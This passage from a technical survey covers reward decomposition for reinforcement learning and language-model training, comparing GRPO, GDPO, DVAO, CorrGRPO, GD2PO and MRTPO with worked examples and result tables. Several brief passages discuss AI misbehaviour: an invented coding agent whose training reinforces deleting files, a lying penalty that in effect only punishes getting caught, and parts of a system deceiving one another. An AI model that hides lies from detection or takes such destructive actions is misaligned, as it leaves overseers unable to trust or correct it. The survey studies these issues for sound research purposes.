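Laroche and colleagues prove that under the last rule, if every learner sees the full state, the learners' updates add up to ordinary Q-learning on the total reward. Separating the terms then doesn't improve learning, for the same reason as in the Key-to-Door task above. If each learner sees only the part of the state that matters for its own term, its problem gets much easier. But the arbitrator's choice then depends on things the learner can't see, and learning is not guaranteed to converge.

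The value estimates reveal an agent's motives only if the learners use the arbitrator's choice. Under the first rule, a high value for a term means that the agent could collect a lot of it by pursuing nothing else, though it may be very unlikely to do so. SAC-D's critic avoids this problem because every output estimates value under the current policy.

For a plain weighted sum, once learning has settled on a policy, the second rule is exactly the equation for the expected return of term $i$ under that policy. Fatemi and Tavakoli (2022), in *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that even with the arbitrator's choice, the value for one term has no meaning of its own, such as an expected return, until it is combined with the others. That seems too strong for a weighted sum with a settled policy, but it does hold while the policy is still changing and when two actions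 tie. Options worth (10, 0) and (0, 10) have the same total, so a trivial change in how the agent breaks ties can swap the two terms' values at earlier steps.

### Changing the weights of a trained agent

Byrnes hoped that designers could edit an agent's motives and see the effect immediately. The theorem supports part of this, but the values describe the current policy, and a different policy may be better under new weights. The values therefore don't show what to expect after the agent has trained with the new weights, which MacGlashan and colleagues list among the limits of their method.

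An invented example shows what can go wrong. The coding agent can patch a module or rewrite it. If it rewrites the module, it can then either polish the result or finish quickly, which involves deleting some old files. Three terms score the outcome:

| Plan | Praise | Speed | Deleted files | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Rewrite, then polish | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Rewrite, then finish quickly | 0 | 8 | −2 | 6 |

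With equal weights, the agent learns to rewrite and polish. At the first decision, its value estimates are (0, 3, 0) for patching and (10, 0, 0) for rewriting, because the estimates assume it will polish afterwards.

Now suppose the designers decide that praise was a mistake and set its weight to zero. The value of rewriting drops from 10 to 0, the value of patching stays at 3, and the agent switches to patching at once. This is what Byrnes wanted, and it is an improvement because the old plan is now worth nothing. In general, if the values are accurate, an agent that picks the action with the highest reweighted value does at least as well under the new weights as its old policy would have.

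But under the new weights, rewriting and finishing quickly scores 6, which is better than patching. If the agent still tries rewriting now and then, further training will lead it to this plan, and it will start deleting files. The designers had no warning of this at the first decision, where the value for deleted files was 0 for both options.

Successor features, which André Barreto and colleagues developed for transferring skills between tasks, partly solve this. As in the theorem, the agent predicts future totals of several features, and a set of weights turns them into a value. But the agent can keep these predictions for several policies. When the weights change, it evaluates every stored policy under the new weights and picks the action with the highest estimated value under any of those policies. If the coding agent had also stored a policy trained on speed alone, it would immediately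 find the plan worth 6, and the designers would see the −2 for deleted files before it acted. The method still can't show what a policy that nobody has trained would do.

SAC-D also differs from Byrnes's design in that its critic trains the policy but takes no part in choosing actions afterwards. If designers changed the weights on the reward terms of a finished SAC-D agent, it would behave as before until they trained it further. The falling-penalty schedule worked because training continued throughout. An agent with an arbitrator compares values before every action, so new weights would affect it at once. Byrnes's argument that the agent will check its values before trying anything new therefore applies only to designs that compare values when choosing actions.

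### What separate values leave unsolved

All of these methods except successor features start with reward terms that somebody has already written and labelled. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2019) tried to do without them in *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning*. In six Atari games, their agent received only the total score as its reward and learned to split its predictions into two or three parts, with an incentive to make the parts prefer different actions. It learned faster than Rainbow, the strong standard agent they had built it on. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, one part came to predict the points for rescuing divers and the other the points for shooting sharks. When the researchers let only the shark part choose actions, the submarine attacked aggressively and soon ran out of oxygen.

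The split was meaningful but unlabelled, so the researchers had to watch the game to find out what each part stood for. This is easy when the parts stand for sharks and divers, but it would be much harder if they stood for an AI's plans about its own oversight.

The label on a reward term can also be misleading. Byrnes has since pointed out that a penalty for lying usually works as a penalty for getting caught. A value function for that term would learn to predict detection, so the estimate meant to flag lies would predict no penalty for a lie that nobody will discover. He has also warned against putting too much faith in adjustable rewards. If the available settings are what he called a "100-dimensional snake pit", where every option leads to dangerous behaviour, a clever way of choosing between them doesn't help.

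In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Byrnes goes further and gives different parts of the agent different rewards. Suppose a camper hears a scuttling noise, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider. If a single negative reward adjusts everything in his brain that led to the experience, he may learn to avoid camping there, but he may also learn to keep his eyes shut or to stop recognising spiders. Separate value estimates for each reward term wouldn't prevent this, because the reward would come from the right term but still adjust the wrong parts of his brain.

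According to the same post, songbirds solve this problem by giving different parts of the brain different rewards. The part that controls singing gets more reward when the song sounds good, while the part that decides how to spend the day gets more reward for practising when the song sounds bad. Byrnes suggests something similar for an AI that designs solar panels. The part that chooses what to say to people should learn from a reward for clear and honest communication, with no credit for better panels. He offers no specific design, and admits that the parts of such a system might try to deceive each other.

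Robotics researchers use separate critics, for example in the 2025 and 2026 humanoids described earlier, but they do so to improve training, not to inspect motives. Separate critics are harder to apply to language models trained with GRPO, because GRPO has no value function to split.

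## Normalising each reward term before adding: GDPO

GRPO adds the reward terms and then normalises the total within each group of rollouts. It could keep the terms separate for longer, even without a value function. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA proposed GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization), which normalises each term separately and then adds the results.

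### Different rewards, same advantage

Take the smallest possible group, with two rollouts and two reward terms that are each 0 or 1. A rollout's total is then 0, 1 or 2. If the totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so GRPO's advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, and the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 again. Totals of 1 and 2 also give this result. (These figures divide by $G-1$ when calculating the variance. The earlier examples divided by $G$, which would give −1 and 1 in all three cases.)

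Liu and colleagues argue that a rollout that satisfies both terms should earn a stronger signal than one that satisfies only one. GRPO loses this difference because it divides by the standard deviation, and the same would happen with a single reward term worth 0, 1 or 2. Adding the terms causes a separate problem because the total doesn't show which term a rollout satisfied.

GDPO starts by calculating an advantage for each term $k$ and rollout $j$, using only that term's scores in the group:

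$$A_k^{(j)} = \frac{r_k^{(j)} - \mathrm{mean}(r_k^{(1)},\dots,r_k^{(G)})}{\mathrm{std}(r_k^{(1)},\dots,r_k^{(G)})}$$

It then adds these advantages, with weights if the designer wants them, and normalises the sums over the whole training batch, which contains many groups:

$$A^{(j)} = \sum_k w_k A_k^{(j)}, \qquad \hat A^{(j)} = \frac{A^{(j)} - \mathrm{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{batch}}(A) + \epsilon}$$

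The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The batch step stops the advantages from growing as designers add reward terms, and without it some of the NVIDIA training runs failed to converge. The advantages in each group add up to zero, so the batch mean is also zero and this step changes the size of an advantage but not its sign.

These are the results for the two-rollout group before the batch step:

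| Scores of rollout 1 | Scores of rollout 2 | Totals | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 and 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

GDPO gives the second row a stronger signal, as intended. The last row doesn't change.

### What GDPO still merges

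In the last row, each rollout satisfies the term that the other one misses. The first term's advantages are 0.71 and −0.71, the second term's are −0.71 and 0.71, and they cancel when GDPO adds them.

Liu and colleagues give a three-rollout example that has the same problem. One term scores the rollouts (1, 1, 0) and the other scores them (0, 0, 1), so every total is 1 and GRPO's advantages are all zero. GDPO's separate advantages are (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), which sum to zero for every rollout. With equal weights, the rollouts therefore contribute nothing to the policy update, although the paper says that GDPO gives non-zero advantages here and so preserves the difference. Unequal weights would prevent the cancellation, but they would also do so under GRPO.

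The signal weakens as the two terms disagree more about which rollouts are good, and exact cancellation is the extreme case. *DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026) calculates the average squared advantage in a group. For GRPO it is always 1. For two separately normalised terms with weights of one half and a correlation of $\rho$ within the group, it is $(1+\rho)/2$ before any batch step, which falls from 1 when the terms agree completely to 0 when they disagree completely.

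A zero advantage can be correct for a rollout as a whole. If the designer values two terms equally and two rollouts each satisfy a different one, neither rollout is better. But each still contains behaviour worth learning, and a method that linked each term to the actions that earned it could reinforce the good part of both.

The coding agent's group from the earlier example shows how much GDPO helps when the terms don't cancel exactly. These are the separate advantages, calculated with the same standard deviation as in that example:

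| Rollout | Bug fixed | Honest report | File deleted | GDPO's sum | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.73 | +0.27 | +0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| 3 | −1.00 | +1.00 | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| 4 | −1.00 | −1.00 | +0.58 | −1.42 | −1.73 |

Rollout 1, which deleted the file, now ranks below rollouts 2 and 3. But its advantage is still positive, so the update makes the delete command more likely. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on training caregiver agents, also objects that under GDPO, a rollout that violates a safety rule can have a positive total advantage if it performs well enough otherwise.

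The deletion counts for more than before because it is rare in the group. If a share $p$ of the rollouts satisfy a yes-or-no term, GDPO gives each success $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each failure $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. A single deletion among 16 rollouts would get −3.87. If half the rollouts fixed the bug and half reported honestly, a rollout that did both would get +2 for them, which is too little to offset the deletion.

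A drawback of this formula is that it can give a nearly mastered behaviour as much influence as one the model still often gets wrong. Suppose 15 of 16 rollouts follow a format rule and half solve the task. After normalisation, the format and correctness terms both have a variance of 1, so they have equal influence on the group. The format term loses its influence only in groups where every rollout follows the rule.

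### Experiments with tools, mathematics and code

For tool calling, Liu and colleagues used the ToolRL rewards for format and correctness described earlier. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models for 100 steps with four rollouts per prompt. The results are averages over five runs on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use:

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
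|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | none | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| 1.5B | GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| 1.5B | GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3B | none | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| 3B | GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| 3B | GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

The third row shows the result of a simpler remedy, which is to run GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. Totals of 0 and 1 then give advantages of −0.5 and 0.5, while totals of 0 and 2 give −1 and 1. This restores the difference in size that the division removed, but the model trained this way never learned the format.

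GDPO's gains are consistent but modest, and they may not all come from distinguishing between reward combinations. The correctness reward can vary by six points and the format reward by only one, so correctness usually has more influence on GRPO's total. GDPO puts the two rewards on the same scale, which in effect gives format more weight. Comparing GDPO with GRPO at a higher format weight would help test whether this explains some of the gains, but Liu and colleagues varied the weights only in their mathematics experiments.

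Those experiments gave one point for a correct answer and one for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. The training ran for 500 steps with 16 rollouts per problem. AIME, a difficult competition for American high-school students, showed the largest differences:

| Model | Accuracy: untrained | GRPO | GDPO | Over the limit: untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
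| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures, but both methods left all three models less accurate on AIME than they were before training. Much of this loss probably came from shortening the responses, since the tests allowed 32,000 tokens and the models often used far more than 4,000 before training. Across the three models and five benchmarks, GDPO was more accurate in ten of the 15 comparisons, GRPO was more accurate in four, each time by less than one point, and they tied in one.

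GDPO also trained more steadily. With the 1.5B model, GRPO's correctness score began to fall after about 400 steps and its longest responses grew sharply, while GDPO kept improving on both.

The researchers also trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on 24,000 coding problems. With rewards for passing tests and for short responses, GDPO's pass rates were 1.1 to 3.3 points higher than GRPO's on four benchmarks. Adding a third reward, for code that runs without errors, removed most of this advantage. GRPO had a slightly higher pass rate on two benchmarks, GDPO on one, and they tied on the fourth. But a smaller share of GDPO's programs failed to run (by 0.7 to 2.0 points), and a smaller share of its responses exceeded the length limit (by 2.7 to 4.1 points).

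### The easier term comes first

Under both GRPO and GDPO, the models learned the easier reward term first. In the mathematics experiments, the 1.5B model reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while its correctness dropped.

Liu and colleagues tried lowering the weight on length with the 7B model. Halving it raised the share of overlong AIME responses from 2.1% to 2.3% under GRPO and from 0.2% to 0.8% under GDPO. Average accuracy over the five benchmarks rose by 0.4 points under GRPO and fell by 0.2 under GDPO. Only at a quarter of the original weight did the share of overlong responses clearly rise, to 4.9% under GRPO and 3.9% under GDPO.

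GRPO's formula is part of the reason. Suppose every answer in a group is wrong. The correctness scores are then all zero, and each rollout's total is its length score times the weight $w$. GRPO divides each total's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. Both are proportional to $w$, so $w$ cancels, and a weight of 0.01 pushes the model towards short answers as hard as a weight of 1. GDPO applies the weight after normalising within the group, so $w$ doesn't cancel there, but if many groups in the batch have only wrong answers, normalising across the batch scales the length signal up again.

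Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *LightningRL* when they trained diffusion language models, which can write several tokens at once, to be accurate and fast. When every attempt in a group was wrong, only the speed reward remained, so the model could learn to give wrong answers quickly. They normalised accuracy and speed separately, so fewer rollouts had nearly identical advantages. They also discarded any group with no correct answer.

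Which term is easier to learn isn't always obvious in advance. *SAW* (2026), which adjusts reward weights to the stage of training, reports that with GRPO on the ToolRL task, correctness levelled off early while the format score kept changing. One might expect the opposite, with the model learning the output format before it learns to make correct tool calls.

### Paying for length only when the answer is correct

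Changing the reward itself worked better than changing its weight. Liu and colleagues replaced the length reward with a conditioned one:

$$\tilde r_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the response is short enough and correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

These are the results for the 7B model:

| Training | Length reward | AIME accuracy | AIME over the limit | Average accuracy, five benchmarks |
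|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% |
| GRPO | plain | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% |
| GDPO | plain | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.8% |
| GRPO | conditioned | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% |
| GDPO | conditioned | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.4% |

With the conditioned reward, GDPO raised the model's AIME accuracy above its starting point while cutting the share of overlong responses from 85.6% to 12.3%. GRPO also improved on AIME, but its average accuracy stayed the same and its responses were longer.

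In the two-rollout example, say one rollout is correct but too long, and the other is short but wrong. With the plain length reward, their (correctness, length) scores are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each rollout's normalised rewards cancel when added. With the conditioned reward, the scores are (1, 0) and (0, 0), so the correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.71 and the wrong one gets −0.71. The conditioned reward also stops groups in which every answer is wrong from pushing the model towards brevity.

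Conditioning achieves this by making the length reward depend on correctness, although GDPO was meant to keep the two terms separate. The length score becomes less useful for diagnosis, because a 0 can mean that the response was too long, wrong or both, and the average score rises when the model becomes more accurate even if its responses don't get shorter. But the designer wanted correctness to take priority over length, and the conditioned reward expresses that priority directly, which a weight did not.

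The weights also work better once the length reward is conditioned. As the weight on length fell from 1 to 0.25, GDPO's average share of overlong responses rose from 4.9% to 13.8% and its average accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.2%. At the lowest weight, GRPO reached 70.6% accuracy with 20.2% of responses over the limit, so GDPO's remaining advantage was mostly in length. Control is still coarse in places, such as on AIME, where nearly all of the change in GDPO's overlong share came between weights of 1 and 0.75, when it jumped from 12.3% to 31.9%.

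Ye and colleagues use a similar condition for image captions. Their model earns its reward for language quality only if the caption's length is within set limits relative to a reference caption. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which publishes notes from failed training runs, recommends making every auxiliary reward depend on correctness. None of its four GDPO variants beat a scalar reward built this way. The plain version, with five reward terms, diluted the signal for correctness. But another variant ran out of memory, so the failures may partly reflect the implementation.

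### Changing how much each term counts

Several groups have since proposed changes to GDPO. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, address the nearly mastered term that keeps its full influence. They multiply each term's weight by the share of its range that the model has yet to gain:

$$\tilde w_k = w_k (1 - s_k)^\gamma$$

Here $s_k$ is the batch's average score on term $k$, rescaled so that 0 is the lowest possible score and 1 the highest, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the effect. If the format score averages 0.95, the correctness score averages 0.4 and $\gamma$ is 1, the factors are 0.05 and 0.6. If the two terms start with equal weights, correctness then has twelve times the influence of format. When $\gamma$ is 0, the method is the same as GDPO.

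In mathematics, Wang and colleagues' method was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, by up to 5 points on AIME, though each comparison rests on a single training run. They also discuss weaknesses in their formula. It doesn't prevent the model from getting worse at a term it had already learned. And if a term is far from its maximum because the maximum is out of reach, for example because the checker is faulty, the formula keeps rewarding an effort that can't succeed.

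*GD2PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deals with cancellation by discarding rollouts. The strict version discards any rollout whose separate advantages have opposite signs. The milder version divides the size of the summed advantage by the sum of the sizes of the separate advantages, and discards the rollout if the ratio is below a threshold. Both also give less influence to prompts that have lost many rollouts.

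In the coding agent's group, every rollout has advantages of both signs, so the strict version would get no training signal from it. The ratios are 0.07, 0.22, 0.22 and 0.55, so with a threshold of 0.5 the milder version would keep only rollout 4 and discourage doing nothing. Both versions avoid reinforcing the deletion but also fail to discourage it, even though the separate scores show that it is the problem.

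The filter still achieved higher tool-calling accuracy than GDPO in most tests, typically by one to three points. These gains are small compared with the spread between runs, which was often two to five points.

### Rivals that keep GRPO's ranking

Jiang and colleagues proposed DVAO, which multiplies each term's advantage by the standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of that term in the group:

$$A_{\text{DVAO}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k \sigma_k A_k}{\sum_k w_k \sigma_k}$$

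They present this as a way to strengthen informative terms and make the terms interact. But each $A_k$ is a score's distance from the mean divided by $\sigma_k$, so multiplying by $\sigma_k$ undoes the normalisation. The numerator is simply the rollout's total reward minus the group's mean. As an identity in their own appendix implies, DVAO's advantage is GRPO's advantage times one factor for the whole group:

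$$A_{\text{DVAO}} = A_{\text{GRPO}} \cdot \frac{\sigma_{\text{sum}}}{\sum_k w_k \sigma_k}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{sum}}$ is the standard deviation of the weighted total. Two rollouts with the same total still get the same advantage. The method changes only how much each prompt contributes to the update, and prompts where the terms conflict contribute less.

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) considers correlated rewards. Its coding task has seven reward terms, several of which depend on one another, because a program must have valid syntax to compile, compile to run, and run to pass its tests. The variance of a total is the sum of the variances and covariances of its terms, so one term with a large scale can dominate GRPO's denominator. In the paper's example, two of three rewards are almost perfectly correlated, but the third has such a large scale that its variance makes up 91% of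 the sum.

CorrGRPO keeps the numerator and replaces the covariances in the denominator with correlations $\rho_{lm}$, which don't depend on scale:

$$A_{\text{CorrGRPO}} = \frac{\sum_l (r_l - \bar r_l)}{\sqrt{\sum_l \sum_m \rho_{lm}} + \epsilon}$$

In the example, the denominator falls from about 3.9 to 2.3. The same denominator applies to every rollout in the group, so the ranking of the rollouts doesn't change, and the large third reward still dominates the numerator. Hu, Jing and colleagues prove that, for each prompt, the reward part of the update points in the same direction as under GRPO and differs only in size.

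Yet CorrGRPO did better than GRPO and GDPO in their coding tests. A 7B model trained with CorrGRPO solved 24.1% of held-out LeetCode problems, compared with 15.8% for GRPO and 16.2% for GDPO. CorrGRPO also helped agents that had to complete tasks while resisting malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs. On one security benchmark, it raised a 7B model's combined score for usefulness and security from 42.0% to 47.9%. From the same starting point, GRPO lowered the score to 31.4%, mainly because the agent completed fewer tasks. The researchers suggest that CorrGRPO works partly because the policy keeps trying varied responses for longer.

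If methods that preserve GRPO's ranking can beat GDPO, telling reward combinations apart may matter less than Liu and colleagues suggest. Some of GDPO's improvement could come from changing each prompt's influence. To test this, researchers could keep GRPO's ranking within each group but rescale its advantages to the size of GDPO's.

### GDPO in other researchers' tests

The later papers also provide new comparisons between GDPO and GRPO on summed rewards:

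| Test | Source | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Llama-3.1-8B, two terms | Liu, Liu and colleagues | 57.1% | 55.4% |
| Tool calling, Llama-3.1-8B, three terms | Liu, Liu and colleagues | 56.9% | 60.7% |
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-7B | Jiang and colleagues | 58.4% | 60.1% |
| Code, average of four benchmarks, 1.5B | Hu, Jing and colleagues | 35.6% | 35.4% |
| Code, average of four benchmarks, 7B | Hu, Jing and colleagues | 47.3% | 48.9% |
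| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B-Base | Jiang and colleagues | 39.0% | 13.4% |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B-Base | Jiang and colleagues | 46.3% | 14.7% |

GDPO usually performs as well as GRPO or slightly better, but it did far worse in mathematics. It roughly halved the accuracy of the untrained models, which had scored 25.8% and 33.3%. Nearly all of the trained models' responses were within the length limit, which means that training had satisfied the easier length term at the expense of accuracy.

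Jiang and colleagues also tested separate normalisation without the batch step. It reached 38.8% and 45.4%, close to GRPO, so the batch step looks like the cause of the collapse, although Liu and colleagues had added it for stability. When many groups have no reward differences left, their advantages are zero and the batch's standard deviation shrinks. Dividing by it then magnifies the remaining signal, which may be mostly about length. In tool calling with the 7B model, however, it was the version without the batch step that fell below the untrained model, at 44.3% against 47.8%, so the step seems to help in some settings and hurt in others.

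All of these comparisons come from researchers with a competing method, who had less reason to find good settings for GDPO than for their own. They still show that GDPO isn't a safe default, because its benefit depends on the task and on the relative difficulty of the reward terms.

None of these reweighting methods distinguishes between tokens in a response. *MemCalib* (2026) points out that GDPO, like GRPO, gives them all the same advantage. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects that GDPO still combines the rewards, just later, and proposes separate policies instead. *Video-FLAIR* (2026), which trains models to reason about video, multiplies GDPO's advantage by a weight for each token, so passages that cite evidence count more than filler. But the weights apply to the sum of its seven reward terms, so a token that affects only one term still receives credit or blame for the other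 six.

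## Sending each reward term to the tokens it concerns: MRTPO

MRTPO (Multi-Reward-to-Token Policy Optimization), which Zhai and colleagues proposed in October 2026, gives each token its own share of each reward term. It keeps GDPO's separate advantages and changes only how it distributes each one across the response's tokens.

In the earlier example of a missing reasoning tag, a uniform advantage penalises correct arguments. It can also reward errors. In one training response to a database question, only the selected column was wrong, but credit from the other reward terms outweighed the penalty, so GDPO rewarded the whole query, including the wrong column.

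In *CriPO*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a summed reward discourages something the model did well. They trained a small model on medical questions, with a second model judging each answer against a list of weighted criteria. In their example, four answers earn 6, 4, 4 and 3 points. The two 4-point answers are the only ones that satisfy a certain one-point criterion, but they fall below the mean of 4.25, so training discourages whatever they did to satisfy it. In over a quarter of the samples, at least one criterion lost its signal in this way or a similar one.

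### Feedback on sentences and error types

Researchers had tried giving rewards a location before GRPO existed. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked annotators to mark the errors in long answers to factual questions, and trained a reward model for each of three types:

| Error type | Unit that gets a score |
|---|---|
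| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | part of a sentence |
| False or unverifiable facts | sentence |
| Missing information | whole answer |

The last token of each unit receives that unit's reward. Leaving out a penalty that keeps the text fluent, the reward at token $t$ is

$$r_t = \sum_k \sum_j \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x, y, j)$$

Here $T_j^k$ is the position where unit $j$ of type $k$ ends, $w_k$ is the weight of that type, and $R_k$ is the score for that unit of answer $y$ to question $x$. Suppose an answer begins with a relevant but false sentence. With the weights Wu and colleagues used, the last token of that sentence gets +0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for factuality, a total of −0.2. If a later sentence is true and relevant, its last token gets +0.8.

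Their experiment on toxic text gives the cleanest evidence that placing rewards within the text helps, because it used only one reward term and one scoring program. One version of GPT-2 was trained on a score for the whole text, and another on the change in that score after each sentence. The sentence rewards add up to the whole-text reward, apart from a constant. Averaged over three runs, toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single score and to 0.081 with the sentence rewards.

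For the factual questions, Wu and colleagues compared their model with one trained on the same annotators' overall preferences. Annotators rated the answers from Wu and colleagues' model better in 30.5% of cases, worse in 24.5%, and tied in the rest. The two models' training differed in the error types, the locations and the kind of feedback, so the comparison can't show which of these differences helped.

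The terms still merge in this design, because PPO adds rewards that fall on the same token and a single value function predicts the total. Someone also has to choose the unit for each error type and collect the annotations. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) works at the level of single tokens, training an extra model to mark the ones relevant to each constraint. MRTPO needs neither annotations nor an extra model.

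### How MRTPO scores relevance

The idea comes from self-distillation. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) had a model write a solution, then ran the same text through the model again with a reference solution in the prompt. The reference changes the model's next-token predictions, and they trained the model to match the changed predictions. MRTPO uses only the size of the change, to choose which tokens a reward should go to. The verifier still determines whether the reward is good or bad.

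The first step is to write down what each verifier knows. Zhai and colleagues' database task has three terms, each worth 0 or 1:

- **Format:** the text block states the required layout.
- **Executability:** for a query that failed, the block quotes the database's error message.
- **Correct result:** the block gives the reference query.

After the model writes a response from the normal prompt, MRTPO builds one prompt with all the blocks and, for each term $k$, another with every block except that term's. It runs the finished response through the model after each of these prompts and records the predictions at every position, without generating anything new. Comparing a prompt with one block to a prompt with none instead would also pick up the effect of adding any text at all.

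The relevance of token $t$ to term $k$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two predictions:

$$q_{k,t} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{JS}\big(p_t^{\text{all}} \,\|\, p_t^{\setminus k}\big)}{\ln 2}}$$

Here $p_t^{\text{all}}$ gives the next-token probabilities when every block is present, and $p_t^{\setminus k}$ gives them without block $k$. JS measures how far each set of probabilities is from the average of the two. It is 0 if removing the block leaves the probabilities unchanged and 1 if no token has a nonzero probability in both sets.

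The last step turns relevance into weights and adds up the terms for each token:

$$w_{k,t} = (1-\beta) + \beta\, \frac{q_{k,t}}{\bar q_k}, \qquad S_t = \sum_k A_k\, w_{k,t}$$

$A_k$ is GDPO's advantage for term $k$, and $\bar q_k$ is the response's average relevance for that term. A fraction $\beta$ of the advantage is distributed according to relevance. In all the main experiments $\beta$ is 0.5, so every token keeps at least half of the advantage GDPO would give it. The weights average 1, so each term's total credit in a response stays the same. As in GDPO, a final step rescales the results across the batch.

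### A query for a table that does not exist

In one of the paper's examples, the model's query reads from a table called `telefone`, but the table in the database is called `phone`. Removing the error message changes the model's predictions mostly at `telefone`. Removing the reference query changes them mostly at the selected column and the condition that joins two tables. MRTPO therefore applies the penalties for executability and for the wrong result mainly to the table name and the selected columns, and the credit for format to the tags.

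A simplified version with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose the response has four tokens, with an advantage of +1 for format and −1 for executability:

| Token | Format: $q$ | $w$ | Executability: $q$ | $w$ | MRTPO's sum | GDPO's sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| answer tag | 0.60 | 2.000 | 0.00 | 0.500 | +1.500 | 0 |
| `SELECT` | 0.10 | 0.750 | 0.10 | 0.750 | 0 | 0 |
| `FROM` | 0.05 | 0.625 | 0.10 | 0.750 | −0.125 | 0 |
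| `telefone` | 0.05 | 0.625 | 0.60 | 2.000 | −1.375 | 0 |

The average relevance is 0.2 for both terms, so the answer tag's format weight is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6/0.2 = 2. Under GDPO the two terms cancel, so the model learns nothing from the response. Under MRTPO the model learns to keep the tag and avoid the table name, although the sums still add up to zero.

If the relevance scores are right, the same calculation also corrects the advantage for the coding agent's file deletion. Rollout 1 had separate advantages of +1.00 for the fix, +1.00 for the report and −1.73 for the deletion, and GDPO gave every token in the rollout +0.27. Suppose the delete command has no relevance to the first two terms and only average relevance to the third. Its advantage is then 0.5 + 0.5 − 1.73 = −0.73, so training makes the deletion less likely.

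MRTPO caps the reassigned amounts in each batch. If they are larger overall than GDPO's uniform advantages, MRTPO scales them all down to match. If the reward terms cancelled in every response in a batch, the uniform advantages would all be zero, and the cap would reduce every reassigned amount to zero. MRTPO can therefore give a training signal to a response whose terms cancel only if the batch also contains responses whose terms don't.

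### Results on three tasks

Zhai and colleagues tested MRTPO on database queries, on instructions with 5 to 13 constraints each, and on the tool-calling task described earlier. They trained on the database task with three random seeds and list five for the other two, though the averages for the 3B tool-calling model fit three runs better. These are average accuracies in percent, with standard deviations across runs:

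| Task and model | GRPO | GDPO | MRTPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 65.37 ± 1.18 | 67.32 ± 1.66 | 68.60 ± 0.15 |
| Database queries, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 70.93 ± 0.32 | 71.55 ± 0.27 | 73.15 ± 0.19 |
| Instructions, Qwen3-4B | 61.12 ± 0.34 | 61.37 ± 0.77 | 62.54 ± 0.32 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.54 ± 0.62 | 56.67 ± 0.77 | 57.36 ± 0.63 |
| Tools (Non-Live), Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78.04 ± 0.84 | 79.30 ± 1.69 | 80.05 ± 1.00 |
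| Tools (Live), Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64.80 ± 0.55 | 67.05 ± 2.40 | 68.66 ± 0.92 |
| Tools (Non-Live), Qwen2.5-3B | 81.81 ± 0.76 | 82.42 ± 0.50 | 82.55 ± 1.17 |
| Tools (Live), Qwen2.5-3B | 69.31 ± 0.11 | 68.86 ± 0.41 | 69.58 ± 0.66 |

MRTPO has the best average in every row, but only the 7B database result is far outside the spread between runs. The 3B database gain of 1.3 points is smaller than GDPO's standard deviation.

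MRTPO also scored lower than GDPO on some individual benchmarks. On BIRD, a database benchmark, the 3B model scored 46.26% with MRTPO and 47.13% with GDPO. On MulDimIF, an instruction benchmark, the 7B model scored 53.50% with MRTPO, the lowest of the four training methods, and 55.33% with GDPO. With the 3B model, GDPO was ahead by at most half a point in three of the four Non-Live categories of tool calling.

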